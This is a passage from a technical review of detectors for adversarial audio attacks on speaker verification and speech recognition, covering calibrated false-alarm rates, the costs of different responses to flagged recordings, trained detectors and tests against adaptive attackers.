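| Parallel WaveGAN vocoder | 0.89% | 3.94% | 13.19% |
| Added noise at 25 dB | 1.38% | 5.40% | 12.69% |
| HiFi-GAN vocoder | 2.94% | 22.09% | 56.75% |
| Demucs denoiser | 57.41% | 81.02% | 93.63% |

These rates are for a single attempt, but an attacker may try more than once. At $\alpha = 0.1\%$, if attempts were independent, an impostor would have a 50% chance of getting in within 89 attempts against the combined detector and within 18 against the Parallel WaveGAN vocoder. Either series would raise many flags on one account, so limiting attempts adds a lot of protection.

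These figures can't be calculated from the overall detection rate. *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (2020) multiplies the attack success rate by one minus the detection rate, which is correct there because the paper measures detection only on successful attacks. The 2.49% of attacks that the Parallel WaveGAN vocoder missed at $\alpha = 1\%$ is instead a share of all attacks. Multiplying it by the 95% attack success rate gives 2.4%, but only 0.89% of impostors got in, because many of the missed attacks had also failed to fool the verifier.

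Other kinds of detectors may not have this advantage. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies detectors of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. For two production detectors, 39% to 44% of the missed attacks worked, about the same as the rate for caught attacks (37% to 46%). The score difference probably does better because it depends on the verifier's own score, so an attack that barely changes that score tends to produce a small difference too.

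The overall detection rate also combines attacks by impostors with attacks that get rightful users rejected. At $\alpha = 0.1\%$, the HiFi-GAN detector missed 20.58% of all attacks, but 22.09% of the impostor attacks got through. A bank that mainly fears impostors should look at the detection rate for impostor attacks separately.

For attacks on rightful users, Wu and colleagues report that the verifier wrongly rejected 1.51% of the recordings with the combined detector at $\alpha = 0.1\%$, compared with about 96% without a detector. The 1.51% understates how often rightful users are locked out, because it includes only recordings that the detector missed. The system discards the recordings that the detector flags, which also locks the user out, although the operator at least learns that something is wrong.

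A weak attack can get past the whole system more often than a strong one. Suppose that 20% of transferred samples fool the verifier and the detector catches 80% of those. Then 4% of all attempts get through, compared with the 0.89% of white-box attempts that got past the Parallel WaveGAN detector in the 2023 tests. The two figures are for different verifiers and attacks, but they show why a tester shouldn't leave out an attack just because it rarely works.

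### Ten attacks in a million attempts

Test sets often contain as many adversarial samples as genuine ones, while a bank may see very few attacks. Suppose a verifier handles a million attempts, ten of them attacks at $\epsilon = 10$, and uses the vocoder detector from 2021. Its detection rates give the following expected numbers.

| $\alpha$ | False alarms | Attacks detected | False alarms per detected attack |
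|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 9.7 | 5,100 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 1,060 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 9.3 | 540 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.9 | 110 |

At $\alpha = 1\%$, fewer than one flag in a thousand comes from an attack, even though the detector catches about 95% of attacks. If $a$ is the share of attempts that are attacks, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{a\,\mathrm{DR}}{a\,\mathrm{DR} + (1-a)\,\alpha}.$$

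A better transform would hardly change this. Even a detector that caught all ten attacks would raise about 1,000 false alarms per attack at $\alpha = 1\%$. For half of its flags to be correct, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.001%, and the conformal rule would then need at least 99,999 independent calibration samples. The published results don't cover a rate that low.

### Choosing the target rate

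With $\alpha$ lowered from 1% to 0.1%, the detector in this example wrongly flags 9,000 fewer genuine users and misses 0.6 more attacks on average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1%, the strictest setting, to 0.5% adds 4,000 false alarms and catches 0.465 more attacks, or about 8,600 false alarms per extra attack caught. Going from 0.5% to 1% adds about 33,000 false alarms per extra attack caught, and going from 1% to 5% adds about 157,000. If each false alarm costs the bank 2 dollars in staff time and annoyance, the three increases cost about 17,000, 66,000 and 315,000 dollars per extra attack caught. A bank that loses 50,000 dollars to each missed attack should therefore raise $\alpha$ to 0.5% but no further.

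The answer depends on the number of attacks. With 1,000 attacks in the million attempts instead of ten, each step up in $\alpha$ would add about a hundredth as many false alarms per extra attack caught, and $\alpha = 5\%$ would be worthwhile. Most operators don't know their attack rate this precisely, so they should repeat the calculation with a low and a high estimate. They should also use the undetected rate where they have it, because a missed attack does little harm if the verifier rejects it.

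It also helps to compare the detector's false alarms with the verifier's own errors. At the threshold where its two error rates are equal, the verifier in the 2023 study rejects 2.88% of rightful users. A detector at $\alpha = 1\%$ would increase refusals by about a third if it flagged 1% of target trials. The best verifier in the 2026 tests of Bai and colleagues has an EER of 0.20%. The same detector could multiply refusals there by six, so $\alpha = 0.1\%$ would be a more natural choice.

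The action that follows a flag may matter more than $\alpha$, because it determines how much a false alarm costs.

### What to do with a flagged recording

Wu and colleagues discard flagged recordings. This is the safest response to a real attack, but in the example, at $\alpha = 1\%$, it would turn away 10,000 genuine users to stop nine or ten attackers.

Automatic rejection also lets attackers cause trouble without fooling the main system. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) demonstrates this by changing texts so that a detector flags them while the text classifier still labels them correctly. The attack raised one detector's false positive rate to between 40% and 80%. On a collection of news articles, 685 attacked texts set off false alarms in that detector, and the classifier labeled 673 of them correctly. The same may be possible with audio if an attacker can alter a customer's recording on its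 way to the bank. An attacker could more easily make obvious attacks on someone else's account until the bank locks it, so a flag should block the attempt rather than the account.

When the detector flags a recording, the system can request a second one and reject the speaker only if the detector flags that too. If the two results were independent, about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms at $\alpha = 1\%$ would remain, and the detector would flag both recordings for 9.0 of the ten attacks. This is better on both counts than a single recording at $\alpha = 0.1\%$, which gives 1,000 false alarms and 8.9 detections.

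False alarms tend to affect the same people. If the correlation between false alarms on two recordings of one speaker is 0.1, the chance of a second false alarm after a first is about 11%, and nearly 1,100 genuine users fail both times. This removes almost all of the second request's advantage over the stricter threshold. The attacker also gets another attempt and can try a different attack, so the second request should at least use a new, randomly chosen phrase.

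**Purifying the recording.** Xin and Lv (2024) argue in *SpeechGuard* that rejecting voice commands may damage legitimate users' confidence in the system. Their defence against backdoors in speech recognition therefore purifies the recordings it flags and passes them to the recogniser. Purifying only flagged recordings limits the harm to genuine users. When Bai and colleagues (2025) purified every recording with their masked diffusion model, the verifier's EER on genuine speech rose from 1.4% to 4.0%. A detector set at $\alpha = 1\%$ would leave about 99% of genuine recordings unchanged.

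A detector based on the score difference already computes a purified score, $s'$, so using it to accept or reject the speaker would need almost no extra computation. But many transforms that detect attacks well don't purify them well enough. Against 200 steps of the basic iterative method, the learned mask only reduced ECAPA-TDNN's EER from 100% to 30%, and the vocoder reduced it to 70.8%. Accepting speakers on those scores would let in many of the attackers that the detector had caught.

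The learned noise from 2026 is a better candidate. It missed 3.4% of 50-step attacks at $\alpha = 1\%$, and the verifier's EER on purified attacks was 3.55%. If the verifier accepted 3.55% of the flagged attacks after purification, up to about 7% of all attacks would get through, roughly twice as many as if all flagged audio were rejected.

Purification may also help falsely flagged users less than its average results suggest. The detector flagged them because the transform changed their scores unusually much, so $s'$ is least reliable for them. A customer whose score drops from 0.70 to 0.45 could fail the second decision as well. Using a different transform for purification might avoid this, but would require running the verifier again.

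A bank's best response to most flags is probably to ask for another proof of identity, such as a code from the customer's app, with an alternative for customers who don't have the app. A genuine user loses a little time, while an attacker has to get past a check that doesn't depend on audio. False alarms then do little enough harm that the bank can accept a higher $\alpha$.

Investigating 10,000 false alarms at ten minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours. The bank can instead use two thresholds, asking for a code when the score is above the threshold for $\alpha = 1\%$ and sending the recording to an investigator only when it is also above the threshold for $\alpha = 0.1\%$. In the example, the investigator would receive about 1,000 genuine recordings and, on average, 8.9 of the ten attacks, and could start with accounts that have several flags in a short time.

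## New attacks and attackers who know the detector

Attackers can't change the false positive rate on genuine samples, but they may be able to lower the detection rate. If an attack produced scores with the same distribution as those of genuine samples, a detector at $\alpha = 1\%$ would flag 1% of the adversarial recordings. In the earlier example with 20 calibration scores, an adversarial sample that scored 0.015 would have a p-value of 14/21, so a detector that flagged it would also flag about two-thirds of genuine samples. The calibration set can't show whether anyone can build such an attack.

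### Detectors trained on attacks

A designer can instead train a classifier on both genuine and adversarial samples. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) did this with a small convolutional network in *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification*. They used two attack methods that alter the speech features the verifier takes as input. The basic iterative method changes every feature value slightly, while JSMA, a saliency attack, changes one value at a time, always choosing the one that most affects the similarity score. The table shows the detector's EER on recordings from ten new speakers.

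| Attack used in training | EER on the basic iterative method | EER on JSMA |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 0.18% | 50.55% |
| JSMA | 10.15% | 0.46% |
| Both | 0.46% | 0.92% |

After training on the basic iterative method alone, the classifier did no better than guessing on JSMA, with an accuracy of 48.61%. The study reports exactly the same figure for other unfamiliar attacks, probably because the classifier called every recording genuine and 48.61% of them were. Training on both methods fixed the problem for those two attacks, but it doesn't show how the classifier would do on a third.

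The strength of the training attacks matters too. Classifiers trained on weak attacks (a budget of 0.3, in units of the speech features) detected strong ones (a budget of 2.0) with 99.83% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 48.61% when the classifiers were trained on the strong attacks and tested on the weak ones.

One classifier trained on attacks against an i-vector verifier, an older design, still separated attacks on a newer verifier from genuine samples well. Its accuracy was only 72.45%, but its EER was 6.27%. If nearly all its mistakes were missed attacks, it caught about 46% of attacks at its built-in cut-off. A threshold that flagged 6.27% of genuine samples would have caught about 94%. The built-in cut-off was in the wrong place, which calibration on genuine samples can correct. This procedure works for any score, including one from a classifier trained on attacks.

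Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) report better results for unknown attacks in *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*. They estimate the perturbation with a denoising network and pass the estimate to a classifier. Their abstract gives an AUC of 0.982 and a drop of no more than 0.03 for unknown attacks. But they measured the 0.982 with a classifier trained on all eight attacks in the test, all aimed at a single speaker identification model. They studied unknown attacks on a different dataset, with four attacks on four models, by leaving one attack at a time out of training. The drop of 0.03 seems to be the gap between 0.982 and 0.953, the lowest AUC on the second dataset's full test set. Three of the four attacks in that test set had been used in training.

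The results for the omitted attack alone are more informative:

| Attack left out of training | AUC | Detector's EER |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.916 | 14.68% |
| PGD, limit on total energy | 0.956 | 9.50% |
| PGD, limit on each sample | 0.980 | 5.12% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.983 | 4.46% |

Of these four attacks, only Carlini-Wagner is unlike the others, which all step directly along the gradient. This helps reconcile the two studies, because a trained detector can often recognise a new attack that resembles a known one but may fail completely on one that works differently.

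Training on the right attacks doesn't guarantee a good detector either. Joshi and colleagues' detector had an EER of 6.34% when it was trained on all eight attacks. The vocoder's score difference had an EER below 6.34% in 15 of the 18 white-box settings that Chen and colleagues tried on ECAPA-TDNN in *LMD*, although the recordings and attacks differed from those Joshi and colleagues used.

A trained detector is the better choice when the operator knows which attack to expect, for instance because the same tool keeps appearing in its logs. It can also complement the score difference, because it examines the recording itself rather than its effect on the verifier. A transferred attack that barely changes the similarity score is hard to detect from the score difference, but the recording still contains a perturbation that a trained detector may find. The detector that Li and colleagues trained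 on attacks against an x-vector verifier was 99.78% accurate on attacks against an i-vector one. Their attacks changed features directly, so the experiment would need to be repeated with altered waveforms.

To run both detectors at a combined false positive rate of 1%, the designer can split that rate between them, with perhaps 0.8% for the score difference and 0.2% for the classifier. The classifier can also help investigators identify the attack method. A version that Joshi and colleagues trained for this purpose picked the correct method out of eight in 86.48% of cases.

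### Attack knowledge in the design

A detector trained and calibrated only on genuine samples may still depend heavily on known attacks, because its designers chose the transform or its settings by looking at detection rates. Wang and colleagues chose the alterations in *FraudWhistler* using adversarial samples from PGD, which was also one of the five attacks in the final test. Likewise, a designer who masks a tenth of the spectrogram because that setting worked best for the masked diffusion detector of 2025 has tuned their own detector to 50-step PGD.

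Whether the keep-or-delete term helped the learned mask depended on the strength of the attack. Against 50 steps of the basic iterative method, the detector's EER was 0.80% with the term and 4.10% without it. Against five steps, it was 16.10% with the term and 7.70% without it. A designer who tested only strong attacks would choose the term and roughly double the error rate on weak ones.

Bai and colleagues' learned noise beat plain noise by about two percentage points at detecting the same attack it was trained on. They also tested purification against FAKEBOB, a query-based attack not used in training. After purification, 3.40% of these attacks still fooled the verifier with learned noise and 3.13% with plain noise, so learned noise had no advantage. Purification is a different task from detection, but this result is a reason to doubt that the two-point advantage would hold for other attacks.

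Designers can also choose settings without using attack samples. To decide how many high frequencies their simplest hand-made mask should delete, Chen and colleagues searched for the value that minimised the learned mask's loss on genuine speech alone. This loss rewards deleting a lot while keeping genuine scores stable. They also used genuine validation data to decide which version of the trained network to keep. A designer choosing between codecs could similarly prefer the one that discards the most information at a given $\tau$, though no study has tested how well that predicts detection.

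### Keeping some attacks sealed

Most designers will want to look at some attacks while they work. They can still get an honest estimate for unfamiliar ones by keeping others out of sight:

1. Group the available attacks by how they work. Methods that step along the gradient belong together, even if they limit the perturbation differently. Methods that search for the smallest perturbation, change only a few values or rely on queries form other groups.
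2. Use some groups during design and give the rest to a colleague.
3. Choose the transform and all its settings, train any networks, compute $\tau$ from genuine samples, and freeze everything.
4. Have the colleague run the sealed attacks once, and report the detection rate for each group at the frozen $\tau$.

If the designer changes the detector because of disappointing results on the sealed attacks, those attacks become design attacks, and the next estimate needs new ones. The sealed set should include attacks weaker than those in the design set, because the classifiers of Li and colleagues handled weaker attacks so badly. Including a verifier not used in the design would test another kind of change.

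With only a few groups, the designer can leave out each one in turn and rebuild the detector without it, as Joshi and colleagues did. The lowest resulting detection rate is more useful than the average, because an attacker can choose the method.

This test covers attacks built without the detector in mind. An attacker who has studied the frozen detector can build attacks that are better at evading it. No sealed collection can include those attacks, because they have to be made for the finished detector.

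### What an adaptive attacker has to achieve

An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack to evade it. If the detector uses the score difference $d = |s - s'|$, this attacker has to get the similarity score $s$ onto the wrong side of the acceptance threshold while keeping $d$ at or below $\tau$. In practice, the transformed recording's score $s'$ usually has to be on the wrong side as well. Testing against an attacker who pursues only one of these two aims can make a detector look much safer than it is.

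In the adaptive test in *LMD*, the attacker knew the verifier (ECAPA-TDNN) and the transform, and followed the gradient of the score after the transform. The paper doesn't mention any attempt to keep the score difference small, which is a weakness of the test.

| Attack | Transform | Fooled verifier before transform | Fooled verifier after transform | Detector's EER, ordinary attack | Detector's EER, adaptive attack |
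|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | Vocoder | 69.2% | 83.7% | 1.3% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | Learned mask | 3.5% | 82.8% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PGD | Vocoder | 64.7% | 80.8% | 1.1% | 12.1% |
| PGD | Learned mask | 2.8% | 73.9% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Vocoder | 41.6% | 84.8% | 1.8% | 9.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Learned mask | 1.7% | 42.3% | 1.5% | 5.6% |

The mask's large apparent advantage over the vocoder may come mostly from attacks that would have failed even without a detector. A system that uses the score difference accepts or rejects the speaker on the original score $s$, and at most 3.5% of the samples made against the mask fooled the verifier on that score. The rest were also easy to detect, because raising $s'$ while leaving $s$ alone produces the large difference that the detector flags.

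The attack on the vocoder came closer to what a real attacker needs, which is samples that fool the verifier both before and after re-synthesis. With the basic iterative method, at least 52.9% of the samples must have done so, since the two success rates add up to 152.9%. The vocoder probably leaves more of the perturbation intact, so a sample made for one version often works on the other. Chen and colleagues conclude from the mask's results that attackers can't fool the verifier both with and without the mask. But their attacker never tried to do both, so the comparison between 1.7% and 12.5% is weak evidence of which detector would withstand an attacker who did.

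### Fooling every altered copy

Wang and colleagues gave their attacker the harder and more realistic aim of fooling the recogniser on the original recording and all the altered copies. They had already tried a version of this attack on each alteration separately while choosing alterations for *FraudWhistler*. The table shows how much more each alteration lowered the similarity score of an adversarial sample than that of a genuine one, at a fixed attack budget.

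| Alteration | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Griffin-Lim | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Artificial echo | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Quantisation | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Compression | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Resampling | 0.34 | −0.09 |
| Filtering | 0.18 | −0.16 |
| Smoothing | 0.43 | −0.20 |

A negative value means that the adversarial sample's score fell less than the genuine sample's. Smoothing worked quite well against the ordinary attack, but an attacker who expected smoothing could make recordings more stable than real speech, and no threshold set on genuine samples would be much use against those.

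Griffin-Lim seems to have become stronger under the adaptive attack, which is suspicious. Wang and colleagues had no version of it that they could compute gradients through, so the attacker had to use an approximation. In *WaveGuard*, Hussain and colleagues found that a rough approximation of this kind didn't work against their mel transform, which also uses an algorithm such as Griffin-Lim, so they wrote a version with proper gradients. The 0.48 may therefore be due more to a weak attack than to a strong transform.

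The adaptive attack succeeded more often against the complete *FraudWhistler* detector as the perturbation budget rose. Its success rate reached about 75% when the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 15 decibels, where the perturbation is clearly audible. The paper's "worst case" accuracy of 84% applies to a much quieter attack. Wang and colleagues derived this figure from a listening test in which 31 volunteers judged 60 recordings each. As the budget rose, the listeners recognised more attacks and the detector stopped fewer, and the two rates were equal at 84%.

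This is the worst case only if a person is listening. An automated telephone line has no listener, so the attacker can accept more noise and succeed far more often than 16% of the time. The listening test also seems to have used only adversarial recordings, in which case a volunteer who called everything adversarial would have scored 100%. Recalibrating the detector at $\alpha = 1\%$ would let more adaptive attacks through.

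### The same transcript twice

Hussain and colleagues tested their speech recognition detector against an attacker with full knowledge of the recogniser, DeepSpeech, and the transform. The attacker tried to make the transcripts from before and after the transform both match a chosen phrase. The researchers raised the attack budget until every defence broke. Budgets and perturbations are measured in levels of 16-bit audio. Linear predictive coding is a transform that describes the vocal tract as a filter and rebuilds the speech from the filter's settings.

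| Transform | Budget | Average size of perturbation | Exact phrase before transform | Exact phrase after transform | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 500 | 215 | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Resampling | 500 | 342 | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
| Mel spectrogram | 500 | 500 | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
| Linear predictive coding | 500 | 500 | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
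| Mel spectrogram | 1,000 | 1,000 | 53% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Linear predictive coding | 1,000 | 1,000 | 72% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Mel spectrogram | 4,000 | 2,461 | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |
| Linear predictive coding | 4,000 | 2,167 | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |

Of the adversarial samples, 81% gave the chosen phrase both before and after quantisation. Their character error rate is zero, the lowest possible score, so they pass at every threshold. Genuine recordings often score higher because quantisation changes a few letters in their transcripts.

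The mel transform was much harder to beat. At a budget of 500 its AUC was still 0.97, but part of that figure comes from failed attacks, because only 34% of the samples produced the exact phrase before the transform. Breaking it took perturbations about 30 times as large as those needed against the recogniser with no detector. These perturbations were 15 decibels quieter than the speech, while Hussain and colleagues put the background noise of a quiet room at about 31 decibels quieter. Anyone nearby would hear them, but there may well be nobody in the room with a voice assistant.

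Hussain and colleagues think speech recognition favours the defender, because the attacker has to preserve a whole sequence of characters through the transform. Someone attacking a speaker verifier has to control only two numbers. The mel transform's success in speech recognition is therefore weak evidence that a vocoder would protect a verifier equally well.

### Attacks on purifiers, and moves in reply

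The 2026 study by Bai and colleagues includes an adaptive test of purification, but not of detection. The attacker knew the purifier and tried to fool the verifier on the purified recording. After 50 attack steps, the verifier's EER was 10.40% with AudioPure, 11.15% with learned noise, 41.60% with plain noise and 53.30% with the variant that adds learned noise directly to the waveform.

These figures can't substitute for detection results. When Bai and colleagues removed the plain noise and scored the same samples directly, the EER was only 2.40%. Most of these attacks would therefore fail against a system that adds noise only to compute $d$. An attacker who tried to fool the verifier both with and without the noise might do much better, but the study doesn't test that.

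The gap between AudioPure and plain noise may also overstate the difference in their real robustness. The two were almost equally effective against ordinary attacks, and their outputs scored nearly the same on standard measures of audio quality, so such a large difference would be odd. The attack may have had trouble computing useful gradients through AudioPure's denoiser.

Chen considers whether an attacker could evade the test for high-frequency energy in pauses by making the whole perturbation quieter. When the limit on the perturbation's amplitude fell from 0.005 to 0.0005 of full scale, FAKEBOB's success rate dropped from 97.87% to 61.47% and its total running time rose from about 18 hours to 99. Some white-box attacks, however, succeed with limits well below 0.0005.

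If the attacker instead leaves the quietest moment of the recording untouched, Chen proposes measuring the second quietest, with a new threshold set on genuine samples. The attacker can then leave that one untouched too, and so on. Chen expects both the attack and the test to weaken with each round. However, the designer has to finalize the detector before putting it into service, so an attacker who can study it can then adapt the attack to it.

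A convincing adaptive test of a calibrated detector would fix $\tau$ at a chosen $\alpha$, let the attacker try to fool the verifier while keeping $d \le \tau$, and report the share of attempts that do both. It would also raise the budget until the attack succeeds, as Hussain and colleagues did, because an attack that fails at any volume is probably faulty. None of these studies does all of this. *FraudWhistler* comes closest. Its attacker pursues both aims against a boundary fitted to genuine recordings, but that boundary isn't set to a target false positive rate.

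### Speaking through a tube

Some attacks add no perturbation for a transform to disturb. In *Tubes Among Us* (2023), Ahmed, Wani and colleagues showed that a person can reliably impersonate other speakers to speaker identification models by talking through a tube. The tube strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, depending on its dimensions, which changes how the voice sounds. They report that the problem extends to liveness detection, which is supposed to confirm that the voice comes from a live person, as it does in this attack.

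This falls outside the usual definition of an adversarial sample, because nobody has computed a small change and added it to a recording. A score difference would probably help little. A tube changes the sound broadly, and a good codec should preserve that change, so $s$ and $s'$ would both be high and $d$ would be small. The test for energy in the pauses would have nothing to detect either.

A designer could train a detector on tube speech, but would have to check it on genuine callers in stairwells, in cars and on cheap speakerphones, which also boost some frequencies and remove others. Asking callers for a second proof of identity avoids this problem.

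### A theoretical limit

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that any detector can stop every small perturbation. In *Detecting adversarial examples is (nearly) as hard as classifying them*, Florian Tramèr shows that anyone with a detector robust to all perturbations up to $\epsilon$ can, in principle, build a classifier that needs no detector and is robust to all perturbations up to $\epsilon/2$.

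Applied to speaker verification, the argument starts from a verifier and detector that together handle a genuine recording $x$ perfectly. The detector passes $x$, and the verifier decides it correctly. For every other recording within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either the detector flags it or the verifier still makes the correct decision. The new verifier receives a recording $z$, which an attacker may have moved by up to $\epsilon/2$ from $x$, and works as follows:

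1. It searches all recordings within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that the detector passes.
2. It gives that recording to the old verifier and returns the old verifier's decision.

The search always finds a recording, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ and the detector passes it. Any recording it finds is within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$, and therefore within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Since the detector passes that recording, the old verifier must decide it correctly. The new verifier is therefore right about $z$, and it can fail only for recordings that the original pair didn't handle perfectly, including the share $\alpha$ of genuine samples that the detector flags.

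This verifier can't be run in practice, because with $\epsilon/2$ equal to 5 levels of 16-bit audio, each sample can take 11 values and one second of speech has $11^{16{,}000}$ candidates. The construction is still useful for checking claims about detectors. A detector that stopped every attack at $\epsilon = 10$ would imply that a verifier can withstand every attack at $\epsilon = 5$. At $\epsilon = 5$, the basic iterative method raised an undefended verifier's EER to 74.04%.

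This doesn't conflict with the vocoder's detection rate of 94.76% at $\epsilon = 10$, which was measured on a single attack that wasn't designed to evade the detector. The argument in this form covers only detectors that always give the same output for the same recording, so it doesn't apply directly to those that add random noise. But when a paper reports near-perfect detection of adaptive attacks at a large budget, a weak attack is a more likely explanation than a detector good enough to imply such a robust verifier.
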